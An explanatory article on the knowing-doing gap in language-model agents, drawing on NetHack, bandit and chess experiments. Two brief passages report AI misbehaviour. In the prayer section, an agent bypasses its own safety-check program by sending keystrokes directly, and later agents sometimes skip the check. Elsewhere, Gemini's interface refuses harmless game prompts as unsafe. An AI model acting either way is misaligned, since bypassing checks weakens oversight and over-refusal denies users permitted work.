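# The knowing-doing gap in language models: describing a procedure versus executing it

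## Describing a task and doing it as two separate abilities

A language model can often explain correctly how to do a task and then fail to do it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. A well-known example comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player's character must eat to survive but some food is dangerous. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six games and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food. Yet when they asked GPT-4o about eating rotten food, it correctly answered that doing so was very dangerous.

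Other deaths followed the same pattern. Models climbed the stairs out of the first dungeon level, which immediately ends the game, even though they described that consequence accurately when the researchers brought it up in a separate conversation. Some died from overeating even though the prompt included advice against it.

The gap persists, although GPT-4o is now several generations old and its NetHack deaths are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (October 2026) traces errors across a full benchmark and identifies the knowing-doing gap as the dominant source for every strong system tested. One of those systems was a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long rationale before it answers or acts.

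### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given any stretch of text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more likely.

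The second stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers use human annotations of queries and responses to train a reward model, which scores new responses. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

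Both stages reward the model for producing good text, and the model's choices don't change the situation it faces next in either stage. Some developers add reinforcement learning fine-tuning, in which the model does act and is pushed towards whatever earns rewards, but most of what a model can say about NetHack comes from text that people wrote about the game.

On its own, the model takes text in and gives text out. Acting takes more machinery. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, put it as an equation: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. An agent is the resulting combination, a model in a loop in which it receives an observation, chooses an action and sees the result. According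 to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the minimum that a harness has to supply is memory, to carry the state of the task from one call of the model to the next, and tools to act on the environment. (The state is simply the facts about the situation at a given moment, such as the positions on a board or the files on a disk.)

The simple harness in *BALROG* first gave the model the rules of the game and a list of available actions, each with a short description. At every step, the model received a description of its surroundings, such as a wall five steps ahead, and for NetHack also a map drawn in typed characters. It saw a history of up to 16 observations. It had to reply with its next action, such as "north" or "eat". The harness passed this action to the game, which returned a new observation. The full record of observations, actions and results in one attempt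 is called a trajectory.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats answering a question as the degenerate case of an agent's work, with one call to the model and no external action. In longer tasks, the harness also controls what the model sees, where the state is stored, how results come back, and when to stop. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a bad score can come from a harness that didn't give the model information it needed.

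### Why the question is easier than the situation

Paglieri and colleagues asked the models, among other things, whether eating rotten food in NetHack has any consequences. The question identifies the game, the food and its condition, and the mention of consequences suggests that there are some. The model only has to complete a statement that players have written down many times.

When the character is hungry during play, the model has to choose from dozens of actions listed in the prompt. The entry for "eat" includes a tip to replenish food when hungry. If the model chooses it, the game asks which item to eat and expects a single letter in reply. This exchange may not mention that food can rot, so the model has to recall that unprompted, from among many other facts about NetHack that are equally true but irrelevant at that moment.

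The rotten-food deaths are less clear evidence, however. NetHack does not mark an old corpse as rotten in its name, so a player has to keep track of how long ago the monster died, and a history of 16 observations may no longer contain the kill. In some of these deaths, the model could have known the rule about rotten food but lost track of the corpse's age. The stairs are a better example, because the agent needs to know only that it is on the first level and that the staircase goes up. Overeating is also useful evidence, because the advice was already in the prompt and the models did not have to recall it from training.

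Acting also differs from describing in what counts as success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, uses the example of booking a flight. An agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. When a model only has to answer a question, the text it writes is the whole outcome.

### Two kinds of knowledge

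Psychologists have long drawn a distinction that fits these cases. Declarative knowledge is knowledge that a person can state in sentences, such as the rules of a game or the steps of a method. Procedural knowledge is knowledge that shows in carrying a task out, whether or not anyone can put it into words. A learner driver can recite the order of clutch, gear and accelerator and still stall at the lights. Someone who has driven for 20 years pulls away smoothly and may have to mime the movements to say what they are. (Philosophers dispute whether knowing how is at bottom a form of knowing that; the working distinction does not depend on the answer.)

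People can have one of these abilities without the other. Patients with amnesia have learned to read mirror-reversed words efficiently while remaining severely impaired at recognising the words they had practised on. One influential theory of skill holds that learners ordinarily start from stated examples and turn them into rules for action through practice. Pretraining gives a language model an immense supply of statements and examples, including records of people's practice, but it doesn't let the model practise by acting and seeing the results.

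*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tests two OpenAI models on both abilities in a market game where sellers compete through the positions they take. GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies roughly 30% of the time, but turned such a description into the correct action only once across 135 judgments. The newer GPT-5-mini did better. Under one of the five test conditions, it described the right strategy and carried out the right action at the same rate, 25.9%, which the paper counts as closing the gap.

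That reading is too generous, I[...]

The paper's table does not support that claim. For the same condition, it lists a remaining gap of 14.8%, or about 4 judgments in 27. The averages could still be equal if GPT-5-mini described the right strategy without following it about as often as it acted correctly without having described it, so equal averages do not show that the description guided the action.

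Teachers use the term inert knowledge for a related problem, in which a learner can express knowledge but not use it. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1929 that keeping knowledge from becoming inert was the central problem of all education. The usual example is foreign vocabulary that a student can produce in an exam but cannot recall in conversation. One explanation is that people tie what they learn to the situation in which they learned it, so they recall it only in very similar situations. The student does not know when the word is useful. Something similar may hold for a model that learned about rotten food from written explanations, since a question about rotten food resembles those explanations far more than a hungry character with a list of items does. This is an analogy with human learning, not evidence about the mechanism inside a model.

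### What counts as a knowing-doing gap

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" comes from management research. In *The knowing-doing gap*, Pfeffer and Sutton (2000) asked why companies fail to do what their managers know they should. The two Stanford professors spent four years comparing successful and less successful firms, and they argued that the gap between knowing and doing was larger than the gap between knowledge and ignorance. Stanford News Service's *Smart talk, too little action plagues firms, researchers say* lists the causes they found: talk replacing action, fear, internal competition, bad measurement and reliance on precedent. Most of these have no obvious counterpart in a language model, so the phrase as applied to models describes a pattern of failure without specifying its cause.

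Two late-2024 papers on game-playing models, *BALROG* and *LMAct*, brought the idea into this field. *LMAct* tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on tasks such as chess, tic-tac-toe and crosswords, with up to 512 complete expert demonstrations in the prompt. The models rarely reached expert performance, and more demonstrations often made little difference. Schmied and colleagues say both papers attribute such shortcomings to the knowing-doing gap.

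Here, a knowing-doing gap means that a model correctly states what should be done in a task but does not do it when performing the task. A low score alone cannot establish this, because at least three other failures produce the same score.

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini failed to describe a correct strategy in most of the market-game judgments, which is enough to explain its wrong actions in those cases.

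A model may also fail because it misreads the situation. In an example from *VideoGameBench* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that takes images as well as text, had to leave a room through a door. It wrote that the door was to the bottom-left of the character, then pressed "down" repeatedly without lining the character up with the door, and stayed stuck on the same screen. Since it had stated the door's position, misreading the screen cannot fully explain the failure. The researchers picked this one trajectory as an illustration, and they caution that many of their examples combine several faults.

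In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation more systematically in grid worlds described in text. They asked models to report the state and also used probes, simple classifiers that read information out of a model's internal activations. The models often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. The researchers do not claim to explain why a given action went wrong, since their measurements show only that the information was available.

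Finally, a system may decline to act. In *BALROG*, Gemini models completed no tasks in TextWorld, a text game with chores such as cooking, because Google's interface flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. The resulting score of zero doesn't show whether the models knew how to do the chores, but it still lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average across the games.

### Where a known procedure can fail

Even with these explanations set aside, a model that describes a task correctly can still fail at several points before completing it.

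The first is recall at the right moment. Before the agent goes up the first-level staircase, it has to remember, without being asked, that leaving ends the game.

The agent also has to act correctly over many steps. A winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and an early mistake changes the state on which every later step depends. An agent that performed each step correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, would complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. This calculation is simplified, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but it shows how a method that is reliable at each step can still fail over the whole task.

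A model that has the right fact must still choose the action. Schmied and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game with several buttons that pay out different amounts, where a good player tries enough of the buttons to find the best one. The models' rationales were correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the actions that followed a correct rationale were greedy, meaning they repeated the best choice found so far. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* finds that a system may fail at this step by not combining facts it has, following an irrelevant cue or picking the wrong next sub-goal.

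Last, the model has to write its choice in a format the tool accepts. Schmied and colleagues' harness searched the model's reply for a valid action after the marker "ACTION=" and executed a random action if it found none. In *BALROG*, an invalid reply triggered a warning and a default move, such as waiting or a step north. A model could therefore remember the right fact and choose the right action but write it in the wrong format, and the game would receive a different move.

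## How researchers test whether a model knows what it fails to do

To measure how often a model fails to act on what it knows, researchers have to check its knowledge and its action in the same state of the same task, many times. GPT-4o's deaths in NetHack don't provide this measurement. GPT-4o knew the general rule, but if someone had stopped one of those games and asked it what to do next, it might have given a wrong answer.

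### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers record whether the model got the relevant knowledge right in each state and whether it chose a correct action. This sorts the states into four groups: both right, both wrong, only the knowledge right, and only the action right. The main measure is the share of correct actions among the states where the knowledge was right. If a model knows what to do in 80 states and does it in 60 of them, that share is 75%, and the other 20 states make up its knowing-doing gap.

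*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* applies this test to 19,663 states from simulated household chores, customer service, web browsing, coding and similar tasks. The researchers asked for the next action and also asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. The model answered each question without seeing the others. GPT-6.1, the reasoning model in the comparison, got every fact right in 94.3% of the states, and in those states it chose a right action 89.5% of the time.

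When GPT-6.1 got at least one fact wrong, it still chose a right action 70.1% of the time, about 19 points less often than when it got every fact right. A right action is therefore poor evidence that a model has the facts. The 19-point difference may also overstate how much the facts contribute, since the states that GPT-6.1 misread were probably harder in other ways too.

The paper puts more weight on another finding, that 85% of GPT-6.1's wrong actions came in states where it had every fact right. That share mostly reflects how well GPT-6.1 reads the states, rather than a large gap between knowing and doing. It read about 94% of the states correctly, so if its wrong actions had been scattered at random, about 94% of them would have fallen in correctly read states. A model that never misread a state would score 100% even if it took only one wrong action. The same arithmetic explains at least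 part of the paper's finding that the share rises as systems become more accurate.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts cases into the same four groups, then subtracts the figure for wrong knowledge with a right action from the figure for right knowledge with a wrong action. In one setting, every task requires an external tool, and the model has to recognise this and then call the tool. The difference was 42.58 points for the instruct version of qwen3-235b and 1.96 points for the version that reasons first.

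Subtracting does help with random slips. Suppose a model answers both kinds of question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Even if it has no particular difficulty in acting, it will show right knowledge with a wrong action in 16% of cases and the reverse in another 16%. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels these out. However, the result always equals the average knowledge score minus the average action score, so a value near zero can hide many mismatches, as with GPT-5-mini in the market game.

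### A bandit with five buttons

The button game in Schmied and colleagues' paired test is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Each button, or arm, pays a random amount around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. In this version, the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The button that has paid best so far may not be the best one, because a better button may have paid badly on its only try, or the player may never have pressed it.

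The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule handles this trade-off with a formula. Before each press, the player works out a value for every button *a* and presses the button with the highest value:

UCB(*a*) = average reward from *a* + α × √(ln *t* / *N*(*a*))

Here *t* is the number of presses so far, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the player has pressed button *a*, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the player favours exploring. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player presses the button more often. If the player has never pressed a button, *N*(*a*) is zero and the button's value counts as infinite, so UCB tries every button once before repeating any.

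An example prompt from Schmied and colleagues lists five presses: green paid 0.3, blue 0.1, orange −0.5, red 0.5, and green again 0.24. With α set to √2, a common choice, the values are:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.79 | 1.29 |
| Red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.29 |
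| Yellow | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

UCB picks yellow, and would have picked it one press earlier instead of returning to green. The greedy choice is red, which has the highest value among the buttons already tried. Blue ranks above green despite its lower average because the player has pressed it only once.

### What Gemma 2 27B knew and did

Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from 2024. They prompted it to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the value of every button and then act on those values, so it didn't have to think of the algorithm on its own. The model played 64 separate bandits for 50 steps each, 3,200 decisions in all, and could write up to 2,048 tokens per step instead of the usual 256. The researchers left out the 2B and 9B versions, which struggled to compute the values and to mark them so that software could find them.

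To score knowing, the software extracted the values from the rationale and recomputed the true ones from the history. A rationale counted as correct if both sets put the same button on top. To score doing, the researchers called an action optimal if it had the highest true UCB value, greedy if it had only the highest value among the buttons tried so far, and other if it was neither. The results, as shares of all steps, were:

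| | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong rationale | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper's summaries of these results don't agree, and the 2026 conference version keeps the discrepancies of the 2025 preprint. The main text puts correct rationales at 87% and the appendix at 89%, while the top row of the table adds up to 90.3%. The text also misreports shares of all steps as shares of the actions that followed a correct rationale, giving 58% greedy and 21% optimal. Dividing by 90.3% gives 64% greedy and 24% optimal, and the paper's introduction also uses the 64% figure. The table is the safest basis, since its cells add up to 100% apart from rounding.

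The model chose the optimal action in about a quarter of the steps where its rationale was correct and in only 6% of the steps where the rationale was wrong, so its choices were somewhat related to its calculations. Random slips can't explain the result, because the model combined a correct rationale with a wrong action in 68.7% of all steps, and a wrong rationale with the optimal action in only 0.6%.

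The model's failure is much narrower than it looks from the percentages. Once a player has tried every button, the highest value among the tried buttons is the highest value overall, so the scoring counts that choice as optimal. A greedy error can therefore happen only while at least one button is untried, and every such error breaks the same part of UCB, the rule that untried buttons come first.

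A model that never presses yellow can also repeat the same mistake at every remaining step. In separate runs with ten buttons and no instruction to follow UCB, Gemma 2 27B tried about 6.5 buttons on average and mostly stopped trying new ones after the first ten steps. The 64% therefore reflects both how readily the model started making a mistake and how long it kept repeating it, so the 64 bandits are a better guide to the independent evidence than the 3,200 steps. Performance improved greatly when the researchers made the models try every button at the start, which fits this reading.

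A sample response from the paper shows the failure. After 11 presses, the player had tried only the blue and green buttons. Gemma 2 wrote out the UCB algorithm, including the instruction to choose the button with the highest value. It gave green a value of 1.47, blue 1.17 and all the other buttons infinity, adding that it would explore those later. Then it wrote that green had the highest value and pressed it.

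It is debatable whether this model knew what to do. In its rationale, it stated the general rule and the infinite values correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them, and it then acted on that conclusion. If researchers had scored the button recommended in the rationale, they would have counted this response as a failure of knowledge.

One possible explanation is that Gemma 2 didn't understand that infinity outranks 1.47. To try to rule this out, the researchers ran preliminary experiments in which they told the model in strong language to follow UCB and prioritise untried buttons, and hinted that an action with an infinite value is strictly better than any other. The findings remained similar, which makes a simple misunderstanding of the prompt less likely. This is probably the paper's best evidence that missing knowledge wasn't the only problem. Schmied and colleagues expect their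 results to carry over to larger models but did not test frontier models.

### What can make a gap look too large

The knowledge question may be easier than the task. In one household state in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, the agent had 31 possible actions. If only one of them is right, a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, while a random answer to a yes-or-no question succeeds half the time. Requiring a model to answer several questions correctly reduces the effect of luck, but the questions and the task can still differ in difficulty. The bandit test reduces this problem because the model chooses from the same set of buttons whether it is identifying the top one or pressing it.

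The questions may also cover only part of what the model needs to know. Suppose an agent is in a kitchen holding a dirty plate, and its last action succeeded. If the sink is free, it should wash the plate, and if the sink is full, it should empty the sink first. A model can correctly answer questions about its location, what it is holding and its last action without knowing whether the sink is full. If it then chooses the wrong action, researchers can't conclude that it failed to act on its knowledge.

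*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* describes a way to check, without running a model, whether the answers to the factual questions are enough to determine a right action. Researchers hold the goal and rules fixed and look at all the states that share the same correct answers. If at least one action is right in all of these states, the answers are enough. Otherwise, the questions omit something necessary. Comparing the states two at a time isn't sufficient, because each pair among three states can share a right action even when no action is right in all three. Researchers can check every state in a small artificial world, but in real data they may find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists.

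Badly formatted replies can produce a gap by themselves. Schmied and colleagues' test harness replaced invalid replies with random button presses, so a reply with a correct rationale but a badly formatted last line could count as a failure to act. In their ten-button runs, Gemma 2 27B gave no invalid actions when it wrote a rationale, and the other models that wrote one gave at most about 3%. Many of the invalid replies came at the first step, when there was no history and the model often responded with a request for a random button. Formatting is therefore unlikely to explain the bandit result, but it can matter much more in other cases. The same researchers could not get Llama 3 70B to produce any valid actions without a rationale.

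Lenient grading of the knowledge test also moves failures from "doesn't know" to "knows but doesn't do". The researchers accepted any rationale that gave the right button the highest value, because Gemma 2 struggled with logarithms and square roots. In the sample response, the model's formula gives about 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green, but the model computed 1.17 and 1.47. Those errors did not affect the right choice. But while any button remains untried, a model can pass the test by giving that button an infinite value, however badly it computes the rest. The 90% figure shows that Gemma 2 could usually identify the button with the highest value, but not that it could carry out UCB.

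Some studies compare knowledge and action on different scales. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), researchers trained a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to separate hazardous medical cases from benign ones. The probe scored 98.2% on AUROC, while the model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

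But AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one, which doesn't require deciding which cases to flag. A detection rate depends on that decision, and a model could reach 100% by flagging everything. A meaningful comparison would set the probe to raise as many false alarms as the model and then compare how many hazards each one caught. Even then, the result would show only that the activations contained the information, not that the model could state it.

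In a fairer version of the bandit test, researchers would show the model the same history in two separate calls. In one, they would ask which button UCB chooses next, and in the other they would tell it to play by UCB and press a button. Both replies would be a single colour, marked against the same answer key. In a third call, they would tell the model that UCB chooses yellow and ask it to press that button, which would catch formatting problems and plain failures to follow instructions. Repeating each call would show how often the model's answers change by chance. The researchers should report all four combinations of right and wrong answers to the first two calls, count invalid replies separately, and calculate uncertainty over whole games rather than single steps.

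If a test checks knowledge and action in separate calls, a model that answers correctly when asked may not have produced that answer while choosing its action. The test therefore can't distinguish a failure to recall the knowledge from a failure to use it. Schmied and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model write the values immediately before it acted. A thorough study would use both designs.

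### When the model rarely knows

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused the bandit test on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and PaperGuide-7B. They had trained PaperGuide-7B, a version of the Qwen model, to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. Each model played 64 three-armed bandits for 50 steps.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed correct knowledge in only 13.7% of steps, and PaperGuide-7B in 16.5%. When the knowledge was correct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct arm 41.6% of the time and PaperGuide-7B 50.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their training reduced the knowing-doing gap.

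The low knowledge scores make that conclusion hard to accept. Guessing among three arms would be right about a third of the time, so both models did much worse than chance. They may have made systematic mistakes in the calculation, or often failed to give an answer that the software could read. Schmied and colleagues excluded the smaller Gemma 2 models because they had both problems.

The models rarely got the calculation right, so the conditional score is based on a small and unusual set of steps, about 440 of 3,200 for the original model and 530 for the trained one. The two models' steps may differ, including in difficulty. The models may have got the calculation right mostly when one arm was obviously better, and a model could choose that arm because of its past rewards without using the calculation. Many of the steps also come from the same games, so the difference of 8.7 points is less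 certain than it would be if the steps were independent.

The gap did not shrink when measured over all steps. The original model had the right knowledge but chose the wrong arm in 8.0% of steps, and the trained model did so in 8.2%. The trained model's conditional score rose because it had correct knowledge more often and acted correctly in nearly all of those additional steps. That may be a real improvement, but each model failed to show the right knowledge in more than 80% of steps, so those steps could not test whether it would act on that knowledge.

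## Games: knowledge that is not used at the moment of the move

After watching models die in NetHack from mistakes they could describe, Paglieri and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of the game with five questions about beginners' mistakes. The questions cover what happens when a player eats rotten food, eats too much, or climbs the stairs on level 1, and whether it is a good idea to use a wand of invisibility on a monster or pray to an angry god.

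The researchers put the questions to seven models from 2024 and graded each model on three things per question: whether the facts in its answer matched the NetHack wiki, whether it correctly concluded that a player should avoid the behaviour, and whether it avoided the behaviour in its own games.

Models don't always get both the facts and the conclusion right. Llama 3.1 70B was at least partly right about what happens on the first staircase, but it didn't conclude that a player should stay off it. Gemini 1.5 Flash got the facts about rotten food wrong but still concluded that players should leave it alone.

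GPT-4o passed all five questions on both facts and conclusions, but in its games it ate rotten food and left the dungeon by the first staircase. It avoided overeating and praying to an angry god, and the situation in the wand question never arose.

Three of the five situations came up for every model. In the table, "knew" means that the model's conclusion was right or partly right.

| | Rotten food | Overeating | First staircase |
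|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | knew, did it anyway | knew, avoided it | knew, did it anyway |
| GPT-4o-mini | knew, did it anyway | knew, avoided it | knew, avoided it |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | knew, avoided it | didn't know, avoided it | didn't know, did it |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | knew, avoided it | knew, avoided it | didn't know, did it |
| Llama 3.1 70B | knew, did it anyway | didn't know, did it | didn't know, did it |
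| Llama 3.2 11B | knew, did it anyway | didn't know, did it | didn't know, did it |
| Llama 3.2 90B | knew, did it anyway | knew, avoided it | knew, did it anyway |

Rotten food accounts for most of the gap. All seven models knew to avoid it, but five ate it. The staircase is a weaker case because four of the six models that climbed it had failed the question about it. Only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B climbed it after having answered correctly. Overeating shows no gap by this measure, since the two models that overate had both failed the question. Their deaths may still show a failure to use the advice in the prompt.

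Play tested the model's knowledge in 24 combinations of model and question, including those from the other two questions. The model behaved well in 8 of the 17 combinations where its conclusion was right, and in 1 of the 7 where its conclusion was wrong. Knowing probably helped, but the sample is far too small to estimate how much.

The exception among those seven is Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got both the facts and the conclusion wrong on the overeating question but never overate. GPT-4o-mini is a milder case. It also never overate, and it answered correctly that overeating is unwise but was wrong about its effects. An agent can avoid overeating without knowing anything about it, because a character chokes only after eating a great deal, and an agent that dies early or finds little food will avoid the mistake by accident.

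### How much the quiz can show

Each model played only five NetHack games in each input format (text alone, or text with an image). The table gives one behaviour grade per model and question, but not how often the situation arose, so a single lapse can look the same as a habit.

The quiz may also overestimate the models' knowledge, because the right conclusion to every question is "don't". A model that warns against anything unusual would pass all five, and all seven models passed the questions on rotten food and angry gods. A better quiz would include actions that sound dangerous but are safe, such as eating an old lichen corpse, which never rots in NetHack.

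The models could also write more in the quiz than during play. A quiz answer can run to several sentences, in which a model may work its way to the right conclusion, but during play the models were prompted for only the next action. GPT-4o therefore had to choose a move from a description of the dungeon without writing down any reasoning, which may explain some of its mistakes. The reasoning model o1-preview did best at NetHack, but it did not take the quiz, so the study can't show whether reasoning made it better at using what it knew.

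### NetHack scores then and now

Paglieri and colleagues used records of human NetHack games to estimate how likely a player is to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. An agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates, with the start of the game counting as 0% and a win as 100%. They did not use the game's own score because winning players finish with anywhere from a few hundred thousand points to several million.

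By this measure o1-preview averaged 1.57%, the best result of the 13 models tested on text alone. Seven of the 13 averaged zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game of 2024, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4 with images. Its five games with images averaged 0.48% with a standard error of 0.48%, which is possible only if the other four games scored zero. Its best game therefore scored about 2.4%.

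Current models get much further. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best NetHack score among games released with the BALROG leaderboard is now 20.61%, from the best of five games played by GPT-6 Astra. Human players who got that far went on to win about one time in five. The leaderboard's headline figure is less useful here because Paglieri and colleagues define it as the average over all the benchmark's games, so a model can rank highly while making little progress in NetHack.

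The harness makes a large difference too. Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, and let it search a complete log of its past observations and actions. The best of its ten first games reached 25.66%, above Astra's best on the leaderboard, though Astra's was the best of only five.

The agent also played runs of five games in a row. The best result in each run averaged 24.5% when the log carried over from game to game, against 13.5% for the same agent without a log. All five games in a run used the same random seed, so part of the advantage may come from remembering that particular dungeon.

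An agent that left by the first staircase in every game could not score this well, so the crudest mistakes of 2024 must have become rarer, at least in the best games. But a progress score does not show whether an agent acts on what it knows or simply knows more. To tell, researchers need a record of the information available to the agent when it moved.

### Agents that write their own rules

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) created such a record in *Agent Plasticity* by letting frontier models write their own rules and tools between games. After each round of play, the model reviewed transcripts and feedback, then edited a folder of notes, strategies and Python programs, which the paper calls artifacts. The model's weights stayed fixed and the next games started with an empty conversation, but the model could read and run everything in the folder.

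Eight models played chess against the program Stockfish, which was set to limited strength, and revised their folders 20 times. Some also played Go and Hex on small boards. The harness listed the legal chess moves on request, so the experiment does not test whether a model that can state the rules of chess would follow them without help.

For every mistake, the analysis asked what the folder had to offer, which gives three classes of failure:

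- **No relevant artifact:** nothing in the folder dealt with the mistake.
- **Artifact unused:** something in the folder dealt with it, but the agent did not use it.
- **Artifact used, but the failure remained:** the agent read the note or ran the program and made the mistake anyway.

The middle class is the closest to a knowing-doing gap, although the match isn't exact. An agent that never opens a file has access to its contents but doesn't know them in any useful sense, even if an earlier run of the same model wrote the file.

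Models differed widely in how often they used the artifacts they had saved. The paper calls a move relevant if at least one saved artifact bears on it, and about 98% of chess moves after the first round meet this definition. GPT-5.6 Luna used no artifact in about 98% of its relevant moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 87%, Claude Opus 4.6 in about 51%, and GPT-5.5 in about 28%. The share was only 2–6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and for three other Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5).

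Those four also made fewer mistakes, about 0.16 per relevant move compared with 0.38 for the others. Between 83% and 99% of their mistakes fell in the last class, where the agent was using a relevant artifact at the time, so failing to consult one was no longer the main problem. Either the artifact was not good enough for the position or the agent applied it badly. Singh and colleagues leave separating those causes to future work.

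Using artifacts more often did not always reduce mistakes. The share of Claude Opus 4.6's failures that happened despite using an artifact from its folder rose from 6.5% at first to 52% in the last five rounds, but its mistake rate barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41 per relevant move.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, used its artifacts less in later rounds. In the harder version of the chess test, it used them in 96–100% of relevant moves from round 2 to round 8, but in only 32–50% from round 9 on. The model and its artifacts had not changed, so a lack of stored knowledge can't explain the drop.

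One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made these classifications from the game records, and it was also one of the players. It checked its own first drafts, and an artifact counted as used only if the logs showed the agent reading or running it. Whether an artifact "dealt with" a mistake is much more open to interpretation. In Go and Hex, at least two thirds of the failures classed as having no relevant artifact came at moves where the folder held something generally useful. A stricter or looser definition of relevance could move many cases from one class to another.

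### Rules that never reach the move

Individual games show how a rule can exist and have no effect. From round 5 on, GPT-5.5's notes and programs contained rules against an early mistake in chess, taking a pawn with a knight that the opponent can then capture, and the model kept adding such rules. But its program also had an opening book, a fixed list of prepared moves, and chose a move from that list before running any of the checks. In round 20 it played the forbidden capture again and lost the game.

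The fault was in the order of the program's steps. GPT-5.5 had correctly identified the mistake and written a rule to address it, but had put the rule where it couldn't affect the decision.

GPT-5.6 Luna followed the advice in its folder, but the advice was bad. Each chess game allowed 64 calls to the model, and Luna had been losing games by running out. By round 20 its notes included a rule to save calls by playing the first move in the list of legal moves, without comparing it with the others. In one game Luna followed this rule at every turn, giving away a knight on move 3 and later allowing checkmate.

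In one case, a stored rule also clearly changed the program's play. GPT-5.6 Sol lost a game after a poor third move and added that move, in that exact position, to a list of moves for its chess program to avoid. Two rounds later the position came up again and the program played a different move. When the researchers deleted the entry, the program went back to the poor move. This is better evidence than a correlation between using artifacts and winning, though it concerns a single position.

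### The prayer that skipped its own check

In NetHack, a player in serious trouble can pray, and the character's god will usually restore its health, but only if the player has not prayed too recently. Claude Opus 5.5 had written a control program that blocked risky prayers, but the agent could bypass this check by sending keystrokes directly to the game.

In round 1, the agent dug down to dungeon level 11 with a beginner's character and had 3 of its 18 hit points left. It prayed by direct keystroke and died with a score of 576. The model then added a rule to its notes to pray only through the control program. In round 10, with 8 of 94 hit points left, the agent waited until the program allowed a prayer. The prayer restored it to full health, and it went on to score 25,822.

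Even after the rule was written down, later agents still sometimes skipped the check and died while praying. The action alone does not show why, because an agent that forgot the check and one that decided to risk it would send the same keystroke.

Six models played NetHack in this experiment and revised their folders 40 times. Only Claude Opus 5.5 showed a clear lasting gain. The table gives average scores in NetHack's own points, which can't be compared with BALROG's percentages.

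| Model | Rounds 0–2 | Rounds 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 5,800 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

All six agents had an expert guide to NetHack from the start, so they did not lack basic information about the game. The amount of stored material does not explain the ranking either. By round 10, Claude Opus 5 had written about three times as much tool code as Claude Opus 5.5 but averaged 1,919 points, compared with 9,015 for Claude Opus 5.5.

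The scores are noisy, however. Each model went through the process only once, playing ten games per round, and the games changed from round to round. Claude Opus 5.5 got 69% of its round 10 points from three games. It also started well ahead of the other models, which ran on earlier versions of the harness.

### What the quiz supplies and the game leaves out

Many of these failures may occur because the game lacks the cue that a quiz question provides for recalling the relevant fact. For example, BALROG's game prompt lists the fatal move only as "go up a staircase", so the model has to connect the move to its knowledge about level 1 without a warning.

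If the explanation is right, a reminder placed where the agent will see it should help. GPT-5.6 Sol's folder contained a file that opened with an instruction to run its chess program at once, without inspecting anything. An agent that opens this file does not need to work out which of its tools is relevant. Sol's use of artifacts in the harder chess test rose from below 20% of relevant moves in round 1 to at least 93% in round 3. This rise fits the explanation, but the instruction may not have caused it.

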